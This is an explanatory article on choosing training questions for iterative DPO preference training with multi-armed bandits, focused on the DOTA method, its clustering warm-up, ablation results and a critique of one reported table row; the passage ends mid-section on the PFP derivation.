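# Bandit selection of training questions for preference data in iterative alignment

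## Iterative preference training and the bandit problem

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. A developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, collects pairs of answers to the same question, marks the better answer in each pair, and adjusts the model so that answers like the better one become more probable. In iterative preference training, the developer repeats this cycle several times, each time using new answers written by the latest version of the model. Writing and scoring answers to a large set of questions takes a lot of computing time, and bandit selection is one way to reduce it. An algorithm treats groups of similar questions as options of unknown value, samples from them, and draws more questions from the groups whose answers look most useful for training. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in probability theory about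 a gambler facing a row of slot machines.

A detailed recent example is DOTA, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026, in the database journal Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment). DOTA combines a training loop already in common use with a bandit that selects which questions enter the loop.

### One iteration of online DPO

The training method in the loop is direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023. Before it, the usual method was to train a reward model on human comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against that model. Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that DPO pursues the same objective with a single loss function on pairs of answers and no reinforcement learning. The original form of DPO runs on a fixed collection of pairs.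 In the online form, one iteration goes as follows.

1. The developer draws questions from the question pool, a fixed set of prompts.
2. The target model, which is the model under training, writes two answers to each question. The sampling is random, so the answers usually differ.
3. A reward model, which is a separate network, gives each answer a number. The answer with the higher number becomes the chosen one and the other the rejected one. A question together with its two marked answers is a preference pair.
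4. An optimizer trains the target model on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. The developer copies the new target model into the reference model, a frozen copy that the loss uses as its anchor in the next iteration.

DOTA runs three such iterations, but the details of the loop vary. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) update the model after every batch of questions, use a large language model instead of a reward model to judge which answer is better, and keep the initial model as the reference throughout. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a loop with 16 answers per question instead of two.

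All this takes more work than training on a ready-made dataset, but ready-made pairs usually contain answers from other models, so the target model gets no feedback on its own mistakes. The mismatch between those answers and the model's own grows as training changes the model. In a summarization experiment by Guo and colleagues, human raters preferred the output of online DPO in 64 percent of comparisons and that of offline DPO in 8 percent, with ties in the rest. Offline DPO also deteriorated after about 3,500 training steps, while the online version kept improving. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using the model's own answers, because the offline runs learned from human labels on old answers and the online runs from machine labels on new ones. Some recipes also do well without the model's own answers. Lambert points to Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models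 of 2025, whose developers took the chosen answers from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one. The theory behind this approach is that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them.

### The loss function

DPO builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Suppose that every answer $y$ to a question $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is then

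$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters.

The step that gives DPO its simplicity is to replace $r$ with something computable from the target model itself. The objective it shares with reinforcement learning from human feedback is to make the average score high while keeping the model close to the reference model, with a constant $\beta$ setting the price of moving away. Lambert works through the algebra. The ideal model for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that relation for $r$ yields $\beta$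 times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the question alone. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same question, the extra term cancels. What remains is DPO's own score for an answer,

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and the loss for one preference pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y^+, y^-) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y^+) - s_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

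Here $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$ given the question $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the target model closer to the reference model. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. The difference inside the brackets is the implicit reward margin.

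Right after step 5, the target and reference models are identical, so both scores are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of a chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The margin becomes $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and the loss falls to 0.47. The margin could also reach 0.5 if both log-probabilities fell, as long as the rejected answer's fell by 5 more. Lambert describes this drop in both probabilities as a common side effect of DPO.

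At the start of an iteration, the loss is the same for easy and hard pairs, so a selection method needs a different score to identify which pairs are worth training on.

The loss itself needs no reward model, but fresh answers arrive without labels, so a reward model is used to decide which of the two is better. Guo and colleagues point out a weakness in this approach. The reward model learned from answers that other models wrote earlier, and as training changes the target model, its answers resemble those earlier ones less and less.

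### Choosing questions before seeing the answers

Zhang and colleagues define the selection problem as choosing a subset of the question pool at each iteration to minimize the updated model's loss. The model trains on a preference pair generated for each question in the subset. In their main experiments, the subset is 30 percent of the pool.

Questions cannot simply be sorted by value in advance, because the value belongs to the preference pair, which does not exist until the target model has written both answers and the reward model has scored them. A question about the capital of France will probably produce two nearly identical correct answers, and ranking them gives the model almost nothing to learn. A request to repair a short program may produce one fix that works and one that does not. The wording of a question only hints at which case will arise. The value also depends on the state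 of the model, so a question that was useful in the first iteration may be useless by the third.

One approach, top-scoring selection, is to answer every question in the pool, score all the pairs, and keep the best. This shortens the training run but doesn't reduce the compute used for generation, which is a large part of the total. To reduce that too, a method has to choose questions before seeing the pairs they produce, then use the results to learn about questions it hasn't tried. It can't do this by treating each question separately, since each needs an answer only once per iteration, but it can if the questions are grouped so that those in the same group tend to produce pairs of similar value. A few answers from a group then help predict the value of the rest.

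### The multi-armed bandit

Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1930s, originally for medical trials, where a doctor learns how well a treatment works only by giving it to a patient, who then cannot receive a different one. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version. There are $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ rounds. In each round, an algorithm picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward. Each arm's rewards come from a fixed, unknown distribution. The goal is to maximize the total reward over all $T$ rounds.

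When a bandit is used to select questions, each arm is usually a cluster of similar questions. A round consists of picking a cluster, then generating and scoring a batch of answer pairs from it. The reward is some measure of how useful those pairs are for training. We call it the bandit reward to distinguish it from the reward model's score for a single answer.

Bandit algorithms have many other uses with language models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists alignment as one of ten components of language model systems where bandits can help. In preference training, the arms can also be things other than groups of questions. LASeR uses a bandit to choose among reward models, LongMab to choose chunks of text, and ActiveUltraFeedback to choose answers.

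The difficulty in every version is the tension between exploration and exploitation. Picking the arm with the best average so far exploits what the algorithm knows. Picking another arm explores, at the risk of a poor reward now and with the prospect of better choices later. The standard measure of how well an algorithm handles the tension is regret, the shortfall against a player who knew the best arm from the start:

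$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

In this formula, $\mu(a)$ is the mean reward of arm $a$, $a_t$ is the arm picked in round $t$, and $\mu^*$ is the highest mean of any arm. For example, suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and both give 0 otherwise. An algorithm that alternates between them for 1,000 rounds picks the worse arm 500 times and loses 0.3 in expected reward each time, so its regret is 150.

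### The UCB1 rule and its guarantee

UCB1 is the best-known rule for keeping regret low. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, defined it as follows: try every arm once, and from then on pick the arm with the largest value of

$$\bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_t(a)}},$$

where $\bar{\mu}_t(a)$ is the average reward that arm $a$ has paid so far, $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked it, and $t$ is the number of rounds played. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the algorithm picks the arm and grows slowly while the arm lies idle.

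Suppose that after 100 rounds arm A has an average of 0.7 from 80 picks and arm B an average of 0.5 from 20. The bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, which makes the totals 1.04 for A and 1.18 for B. The rule picks B despite its lower average, because an average from 20 picks is less certain and B may be better than it looks. Slivkins explains that an arm can have a large total because its rewards have been high or because the algorithm has tried it too little, and either is a reason to pick it.

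The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality for averages of bounded random quantities. For an arm with a given number of picks, the chance that its true mean lies above its average plus the bonus is at most $1/t^4$. The upper bound for the best arm is therefore almost always above that arm's true mean, so an inferior arm can be picked only while its bonus is large compared with its gap to the best arm, and each pick shrinks that bonus. Auer and colleagues show that after $n$ rounds, the expected number of picks of an inferior arm with gap $\Delta$ is at most $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ plus a small constant. Regret therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and Lai and Robbins had already shown that no algorithm can do better than logarithmic growth.

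The regret bound becomes useful only after many rounds. For the two arms above, with their gap of 0.3, the bound after 1,000 rounds is about 185, which is worse than the regret of 150 from plain alternation. After 100,000 rounds the bound is about 308, while alternation's regret is 15,000. UCB1 usually does better than its bound, so it may still beat alternation over short runs, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. A bandit that must divide a few hundred picks among many clusters is in this short-run range, where the bound guarantees little.

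Auer and colleagues also make two assumptions. First, rewards must lie between 0 and 1, or within a known range that can be rescaled to that interval, because the bonus is calibrated to that spread. If rewards vary over a range of hundreds, a bonus of 0.5 is negligible and the rule hardly explores. Second, each arm's mean reward must stay the same. The rewards need not be fully independent of one another, but an arm's expected reward must not depend on what happened before. In their conclusion, Auer and colleagues name changing means as a problem for further work. Iterative preference training collects pairs to change the model whose performance determines the rewards, so the means can change during training.

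A subtler mismatch lies in the definition of regret, which compares the algorithm with a player who picks the single best arm in every round. That would be a poor way to train a language model. A cluster has a finite number of questions, and the model probably learns less from the hundredth pair than from the first, because the hundredth resembles many pairs already in the training set. Exploration in a bandit helps find the best arm. In question selection it also spreads the training data over different kinds of questions, and Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they equate exploration with diversity. These two purposes may require different amounts of exploration, and the regret guarantee covers only the first.

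### Uniform selection and greedy selection

Two much simpler rules mark the ends of the range in which a bandit operates. Uniform selection draws questions at random with equal probability and ignores all results. Over a set of arms, that amounts to exploring forever: as *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) puts the contrast, equal allocation gives each of $K$ arms the same share of the picks, whereas UCB soon concentrates on the better ones. The regret of equal allocation grows in proportion to the number of rounds. (Drawing uniformly from the question pool gives each cluster a share in proportion to its size, so it matches equal allocation over clusters only when they are equally large.)

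Greedy selection always picks the arm with the highest average so far, with no exploration bonus. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) notes that this rule does not explore and suffers from suffix failures, runs in which the algorithm at some point permanently stops choosing the best arm. With the two arms from before, there is a 6 percent chance (0.1 × 0.6) that the better arm gives a reward of 0 on its first try and the worse arm gives a reward of 1. The better arm's average then stays at 0 while the worse arm's average can never fall to 0, so the greedy rule picks the worse arm in every later round. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the failure of greedy selection to motivate deliberate exploration.

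Multiplying UCB1's bonus by an adjustable factor lets the algorithm range between the two extremes. A factor of zero gives greedy selection. With a very large factor, the averages become irrelevant and the algorithm chooses all arms nearly equally often. The factor derived from theory lies in between, but a different one often works better in experiments. Auer and colleagues found that a variant with a bonus adapted to each arm's variance did substantially better than UCB1 in almost all their tests, though they could not prove a regret bound for it.

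Uniform selection does very badly on regret, but it keeps the mix of topics that the pool's designers intended and needs no score to serve as a reward. Regret measures only the bandit reward, so if that reward is a poor guide to what the model will learn, an algorithm can have very low regret and still choose a worse training set than random selection would. Whether bandit selection is worthwhile therefore depends at least as much on the choice of score as on the rule for picking arms.

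### DOTA in outline

Zhang and colleagues report that DOTA matches the accuracy of training on the whole question pool with about a third of the computation. DOTA has five steps: grouping, picking, generating, scoring, and training.

The system groups the questions only once, at the start. The target model answers a random 3 percent of them, and the developers use the resulting pairs to tune an embedding model, a network that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then uses these numbers to divide the whole pool into clusters. Next, the bandit picks the cluster with the highest upper confidence bound, computed with a bonus that fades faster than the one in UCB1. The system samples a batch of questions from that cluster, the target model generates the answers, and the reward model labels one answer in each pair as chosen.

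Each pair is scored by its preference perplexity, the log-probability of the rejected answer minus that of the chosen answer under the target model. The score is high when the target model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. The reward model affects the score only by determining which answer is chosen and which is rejected. A cluster's estimated bandit reward is the average score of all pairs it has produced so far, and it is updated with each new batch before the next pick.

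The cycle of picking, generating and scoring repeats until the new pairs reach the chosen share of the pool. The target model is then trained on all the pairs from that iteration together. The trained model becomes both the new target model and the new reference model, and the bandit resumes picking clusters. Different questions may now be hard for the new target model.

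## Grouping questions so that they can serve as arms

A single question makes a poor arm because the target model answers it at most once per iteration, which leaves no repeated scores to average. Over DOTA's three iterations, a question could produce at most three scores, each from a different version of the model and each dependent on which two answers were sampled. If every question in a pool of 200,000 were its own arm, UCB1's first pass over the arms would also require the model to answer the whole pool.

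Clusters avoid this problem by combining evidence across questions. If a developer divides the same pool into 125 clusters and pays for answers to 30 percent of the questions, the bandit receives an average of 480 pairs per cluster.

Grouping questions helps more when the scores within a cluster are similar. Suppose that scores across the pool follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, and that differences between clusters account for 10 percent of the variance. The standard deviation is then about 16 for the cluster averages and about 47 for the scores within a cluster. After 100 pairs, the standard error of a cluster's average is about 5, so the bandit can distinguish good clusters from bad ones fairly easily. But taking the best 30 percent of clusters would raise the average score by only about 18, while taking the best 30 percent of individual pairs would raise it by 58. In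 general, if differences between clusters account for a share $\rho$ of the variance, choosing whole clusters captures roughly $\sqrt{\rho}$ of the possible improvement in the score. The developer has to form the clusters before the answers exist, so $\rho$ depends on how much the text of a question reveals about the pair it will produce.

### Quad, the forerunner of DOTA

Chi Zhang, DOTA's first author, and three of the paper's other authors had already used clusters as arms in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Harnessing Diversity for Important Data Selection in Pretraining Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presented Quad, a system that chooses pretraining texts. Quad chose from SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding model turned about 600 million texts into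 vectors, and a clustering algorithm divided them into 10,000 clusters of about 60,000 texts each.

The bandit reward in Quad is an influence score, which uses gradients to estimate how much training on a text would lower the model's loss on a reference set. Scoring every text would take far too much compute, so in each round Quad picks the clusters with the highest upper confidence bounds, scores a sample from each, and updates the clusters' average scores. It then adds 5 percent of a cluster to the training set if the cluster's average score is above a threshold.

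A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens chosen by Quad averaged 42.94 percent on nine benchmarks. The same model averaged 41.55 percent when trained on randomly chosen texts, and the best competing selection method reached 42.01 percent. Quad used 19 percent more computation than random choice, so it saved computation only relative to methods that score the entire pool.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the bandit was needed. They drew the same amount of text at random from the 150, 500 or 1,000 clusters with the highest influence, and the resulting models averaged 42.04, 42.48 and 41.67. All three scored below Quad, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in the top clusters. Diversity can't be the whole explanation, because the 1,000 clusters were more diverse than the 500 and did worse. The bandit's lead also depends on how much weight its exploration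 bonus gets. Quad multiplies the bonus by 0.002, and with a factor of 0.0015 or 0.0025 its average fell to 42.38 or 42.34, slightly below the 42.48 from the top 500 clusters. The factor used for the main result is the one that did best on the same nine benchmarks.

In the conference version, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) added experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training it on 100 billion tokens chosen by Quad gave results comparable to training on 400 billion tokens drawn at random. They wrote that they used a bandit because influence scores fluctuate within each cluster, which creates uncertainty.

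DOTA took the clusters, the bandit and even the embedding model from Quad, but preference training adds a difficulty. Quad selects pretraining texts, which are complete before selection begins, so each embedding describes exactly what the model will train on. DOTA can embed only the question, which is just part of the data used in preference training.

### The warm-up stage

Questions with similar wording can lead to very different answers. "How do I kill a Python process?" calls for a command, and "How do I kill a python?" may call for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues argue that clusters based on questions alone will therefore mix different kinds of question-answer pairs. Clustering the complete pairs would avoid this, but the target model would first have to answer every question in the pool. As a compromise, they train the embedding model on a small sample of pairs in a warm-up stage, so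 that it learns what kind of pair a question tends to produce.

1. DOTA generates preference pairs for the random 3 percent sample of the pool.
2. An optimizer tunes the embedding model, a public network called bge-large-en-v1.5, on these pairs.
3. The tuned model converts every question in the pool into a vector. This step needs no answers, so it is cheap.
4. The k-means algorithm groups the vectors. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each question to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its questions, and repeats until the groups settle.

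Step 2 uses a contrastive loss, a type of loss that rewards a network for matching items that belong together and separating those that don't. Let $x_i$ be a question from the sample and $p_i$ the complete text of its preference pair, with the question and both answers. The loss for question $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(x_i,\,p_i)}}{e^{\text{sim}(x_i,\,p_i)} + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\text{sim}(x_i,\,p_j)}},$$

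where $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The pairs $p_j$ belong to other questions and serve as negative examples. The fraction is large when the question's vector is closer to its own pair than to the others.

For a question with seven negative examples, the loss is $\log 8$, about 2.08, if all eight similarities are equal. With a similarity of 0.9 to its own pair and 0.5 to each of the others, the loss is 1.74. If training moves these values to 0.95 and 0.1, it falls to 1.38. Contrastive methods often divide the similarities by a small constant called the temperature, which magnifies the differences between them, but the formula in the DOTA paper has no temperature.

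Minimizing this loss makes a question's vector reflect the content of its pair. Questions whose answers have similar content then end up near each other, even if the questions are worded differently. However, the loss does not include preference perplexity, the score DOTA uses as its bandit reward. Two pairs about the same topic can have very different scores, for instance because the target model assigns the better answer a high probability in one pair and a low probability in the other. The warm-up therefore improves the clusters for the bandit only to the extent that pairs with similar content also have similar scores.

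The clusters also reflect only the answers of the initial target model. By the third iteration, the model may answer the same questions differently, but the clusters stay the same.

### How much the warm-up contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested the warm-up on Llama-3-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-1.7B, three open models with 8, 4 and 1.7 billion parameters. Most of their experiments drew questions from HH-RLHF, a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. The objective score is a trained model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks with fixed answers, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams. For the open-ended score, language models judge the trained model's free-form answers to four sets of prompts.

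The next table shows the open-ended scores for different sizes of the warm-up sample, with uniform selection for comparison.

| Warm-up sample | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform selection | 57.21 | 69.20 | 69.21 |
| 0% | 60.38 | 71.76 | 70.19 |
| 3% | 61.88 | 73.00 | 72.93 |
| 10% | 61.97 | 73.17 | 73.02 |
| 25% | 62.11 | 73.31 | 73.16 |

A 3 percent warm-up sample adds 1.8 points on average, and enlarging it adds about 0.3 more. With questions from UltraChat-200k, a collection of chatbot conversations, the average rose from 57.37 without a warm-up to 59.10 at 3 percent and 59.60 at 25 percent. There is a strong case for stopping at 3 percent, because a 25 percent sample requires nearly as many answers as a full iteration of training, and DOTA uses the warm-up pairs only to tune the embedding model, not to train the target model.

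Without the warm-up, DOTA retains about two thirds of its gain over uniform selection for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-4B, and about a quarter for Qwen-3-1.7B. This suggests that the bandit can already benefit from ordinary embeddings, and that the warm-up improves on them.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the warm-up with other ways of forming clusters. One alternative keeps the 3 percent sample but trains the embedding model to match each question with a paraphrase of itself, without using the answers. The others group questions by the target model's answer length, by entropy (a measure of how uncertain the target model is when it answers), or by reward gap (the difference between the two answers' reward-model scores). This time they reported objective scores. The cost column gives the number of arithmetic operations for Llama-3-8B, in units of $10^{18}$.

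| Basis for the clusters | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation (untuned embeddings) | 39.25 | 49.44 | 42.89 | 5.82 |
| Paraphrases | 39.67 | 49.20 | 43.73 | 5.95 |
| Answer length | 40.38 | 50.06 | 43.89 | 7.76 |
| Entropy | 41.19 | 51.02 | 44.47 | 8.16 |
| Reward gap | 40.56 | 51.61 | 43.72 | 10.37 |
| DOTA's warm-up | 42.79 | 52.60 | 45.57 | 5.97 |

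DOTA's warm-up scores 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than the best alternative, depending on the model. Length, entropy and reward gap take a lot of compute because they require answers to every question in the pool before clustering can start, yet they do worse despite this extra information. Zhang and colleagues object that clusters based on answer length mix unrelated topics, and the same is probably true of any clusters built on a single number. When the bandit explores a neglected cluster of this kind, it doesn't reach a neglected topic. Clusters in DOTA have to both predict the bandit reward and divide the pool by subject.

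### The row that matches uniform selection

The accuracies for untuned embeddings in this experiment are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for uniform selection (39.25, 49.44 and 42.89), which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The costs also agree up to rounding on all three models. The results should differ because the bandit still favours clusters with high scores when the embeddings are untuned, so it should choose different questions than a random draw would. Different questions lead to answers of different lengths, which changes the cost, and to a differently trained model.

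The result is also hard to reconcile with the test of warm-up sizes. A warm-up of 0 percent appears to be the same setup as untuned embeddings, yet it beat uniform selection by 3.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points on open-ended tasks. The two tests use different benchmarks, and a method could help on open-ended tasks but not on objective ones. That would explain why the objective scores are similar, but not why they are identical.

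The most likely explanation is that the results for uniform selection ended up in the wrong row. If so, untuned embeddings have no valid objective score. The best estimate of the warm-up's effect then comes from the open-ended tasks, where it added 1.5, 1.2 and 2.7 points, and most of the benefit on the two larger models would come from ordinary clusters combined with the bandit. A developer who skipped the warm-up would lose some accuracy but still do clearly better than random choice.

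If the row is correct, clusters from a standard embedding model would not help the bandit on objective benchmarks, and DOTA's entire gain of 2.7 to 3.5 points would depend on tuning the embeddings with a 3 percent sample. Zhang and colleagues treat the row as a real result and attribute it to the lack of information in the questions alone. The paraphrase variant gives this reading some support, because it also relies on questions alone and differs from uniform selection by only +0.4, −0.2 and +0.8 points. So even if the row is an error, clusters that ignore the answers may do little to raise objective scores.

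A rerun with untuned embeddings, scored on both kinds of benchmark, would settle the question, and so would a log of the original run. The DOTA paper names a code repository and a technical report that could be checked for the log. Without either the rerun or the log, the size of the warm-up's contribution is uncertain, and the comparison with untuned embeddings shouldn't count as evidence for it.

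### The number of clusters

A developer also has to decide how many clusters to form. With too few, each cluster mixes questions of very different value, so its average poorly predicts the value of any one question. With too many, the bandit has only a few pairs from each. In a pool of 200,000 questions with a 30 percent budget, 2,000 clusters would average 30 pairs each, while five would average 12,000.

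Zhang and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 5 to 2,000 on HH-RLHF. Accuracy was stable between 50 and 250 clusters, about 0.5 points lower with 5, and 0.7 to 0.8 points lower with 2,000. They explain the drop at 2,000 by saying that many clusters produce similar pairs, so exploring more of them adds little diversity. Noisy averages could also cause the drop, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

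The number of clusters was chosen with the elbow method, which plots the average distance from questions to their cluster centres against the number of clusters and finds the point beyond which adding clusters barely reduces that distance. For HH-RLHF, this gave 125 clusters, well inside the stable range.

Five clusters preserve most of DOTA's lead over uniform selection, which is surprising because they can separate little more than the broadest types of question. This suggests that much of the gain comes from drawing more from some broad types than from others. If so, a developer might get a similar result by adjusting the mix of a few categories by hand. The five-cluster result also makes the figures for untuned embeddings even stranger, since 125 clusters from a good general embedding model should capture at least the broad types.

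The right number of clusters probably depends on the pool. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that Quad worked best with around 10,000 clusters and got worse with 1,000 or 500,000, but their pool held hundreds of millions of texts. The clustering algorithm seems to matter less, since Quad's results held up when they replaced k-means with three other standard algorithms.

### Whether the items in a cluster score alike

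Everything so far assumes that a cluster's average is a useful guide to its members. The DOTA experiments support this only indirectly, through the accuracy of the trained models. *ClusterUCB*, by a different group (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), tests it more directly, but for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from ready-made answers. It uses a bandit to select training examples and scores each example by the similarity between its gradient and the gradients of examples from a target task. The group built 150 clusters from the gradients themselves, so examples in the same cluster should score alike almost by construction.

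The bandit could score 20 percent of the pool, and the best quarter of those examples, 5 percent of the pool, went into the training set. Wang and colleagues then scored the whole pool to find the true top 5 percent and measured how much of it each rule had recovered.

| Rule for picking clusters | MMLU | TydiQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cluster | 20.1% | 19.4% | 25.8% | 22.6% |
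| UCB1 | 26.2% | 23.1% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| Average plus one standard deviation | 77.2% | 69.0% | 93.8% | 71.5% |

The columns are target tasks: general knowledge, questions in several languages, school mathematics and programming. Except in mathematics, UCB1 was only 2 to 6 points better than picking clusters at random. Adding the standard deviation of a cluster's scores to its average made a very large difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the average alone isn't enough. They think the best examples are often in clusters whose scores vary widely, and that the average hides these examples.

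The scale of the exploration bonus may be another reason. UCB1's bonus is designed for rewards that vary over a range of about 1, and similarities between gradients probably vary much less. The bonus would then outweigh the differences between clusters, and UCB1 would pick them almost evenly regardless of their averages. The experiment does not separate this effect from a real weakness of averages.

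The result also applies only partly to DOTA. Wang and colleagues discard three quarters of the examples they score, so a cluster with a few excellent items and many poor ones is useful to them. DOTA trains on every pair it generates, so the average is the right measure of a cluster, and a wide spread is no advantage. The spread limits what DOTA can achieve, because it must accept the poor pairs in a good cluster along with the rest. Zhang and colleagues could measure this limit with data that DOTA already produces, by calculating how much of the variance in preference perplexity lies between clusters rather than within them.

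ClusterUCB supports DOTA's design on two other points. Recovery was worst with 10 clusters, clearly better with 50, and changed little between 50 and 200, a range close to the one in which DOTA is stable. Wang and colleagues found that clusters formed at the start stayed fairly compact during training. This mildly supports forming clusters only once, although their clusters came from gradients and DOTA's come from text.

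### Questions unlike the warm-up sample

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding model learns the link between questions and pairs from a small warm-up sample, so the link may fail for questions very different from those in the sample. A random sample of 3 percent covers common topics well but rare ones poorly. If a pool of 200,000 questions contains 20 on an unusual topic, the sample has a 54 percent chance of including none of them.

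The k-means algorithm assigns every question to a cluster, even one that is far from all the centres. An unusual question is therefore grouped with questions that may have little in common with it, and the bandit estimates its value from the cluster's average. If that average is low, DOTA will rarely generate answers to the question, even if its own pair would be useful. This could matter for harmlessness training, where a developer may care most about rare kinds of dangerous request. Uniform selection at a rate of 30 percent gives unusual questions the same chance as any others, so it would draw, on average, 6 of every 20 in each iteration. A developer using DOTA could get similar protection by reserving part of the budget for random draws among the questions farthest from their cluster centres, though this would produce some pairs with low scores.

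## Scoring a preference pair by the model's own probabilities

DOTA averages a score called preference perplexity (PFP) over each cluster. Zhang and colleagues want the pairs that would change the model most, so they start from the gradient of the DPO loss, which sets how far and in which direction the optimizer moves each parameter. They reason that a large gradient means the model hasn't yet fitted the pair, and they present PFP as a way to estimate the gradient's size with little compute.

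### From the DPO gradient to PFP

The gradient of the loss for one preference pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}, \qquad w = \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y^-) - s_\theta(x,y^+)\big).$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. It is near 0 if the chosen answer has gained a lot of probability relative to the rejected one since the reference model was last copied, near 1 if it has lost a lot, and exactly 1/2 if nothing has changed. The remaining factor is the gradient of the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The reference model appears only in the weight, because its probabilities don't depend on $\theta$.

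Zhang and colleagues first argue that the weight is nearly constant. Right after a refresh, when the developer has just copied the target model into the reference model, the weight is 1/2 for every pair. Training then moves the two models apart. To limit this drift, DOTA refreshes the reference model again whenever

$$\left| \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} \right| \ge \frac{1}{\beta^{1-c}}$$

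for any pair, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 1/2$, the threshold is $1/\sqrt{0.1}$, about 3.16. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives an implicit reward margin of at most 0.316 in either direction, so the weight stays between 0.42 and 0.58. Replacing it with 1/2 yields

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}.$$

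The factor $\beta/2$ is the same for all pairs and doesn't affect their ranking. Zhang and colleagues then drop the gradient sign and use the log-ratio itself as the score:

$$\text{PFP}(x, y^+, y^-) = \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

They justify this by claiming that a larger log-ratio always produces a larger gradient, and that the pairs that confuse the model most are therefore "mathematically guaranteed to provide the strongest learning signals."

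### Why the score needs no extra model pass

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, computing a probability for each token before sampling it. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. If the software stores these values during generation, computing PFP takes one subtraction per pair. When the sampling procedure sharpens the probabilities or excludes unlikely tokens, the software has to store the values from before that adjustment. Computing the exact DPO loss would normally also require running both answers through a second network, the reference model, and an exact gradient would require a backward pass through the target model.

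In DOTA's own loop, however, the reference model is identical to the model being trained until training starts, so the exact loss can be calculated at scoring time without extra computation. But the loss is then $\ln 2$ for every pair, so it cannot be used to rank them.

This complicates the description of PFP as an approximation to the loss, since the loss is the same for every pair. Zhang and colleagues also mention an experiment that compares PFP with an ideal score, the exact DPO loss. Under the algorithm they describe, every pair would tie on that score, so the comparison makes sense only if the loss uses an older reference model.

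### The gap in the derivation

The argument about the weight is sound and holds exactly at the moment of scoring. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach the same starting point with a simplified linear model of DPO. Every pair begins with a margin of zero and a weight of 1/2, and training on it moves the model along the difference between the features of its two answers.

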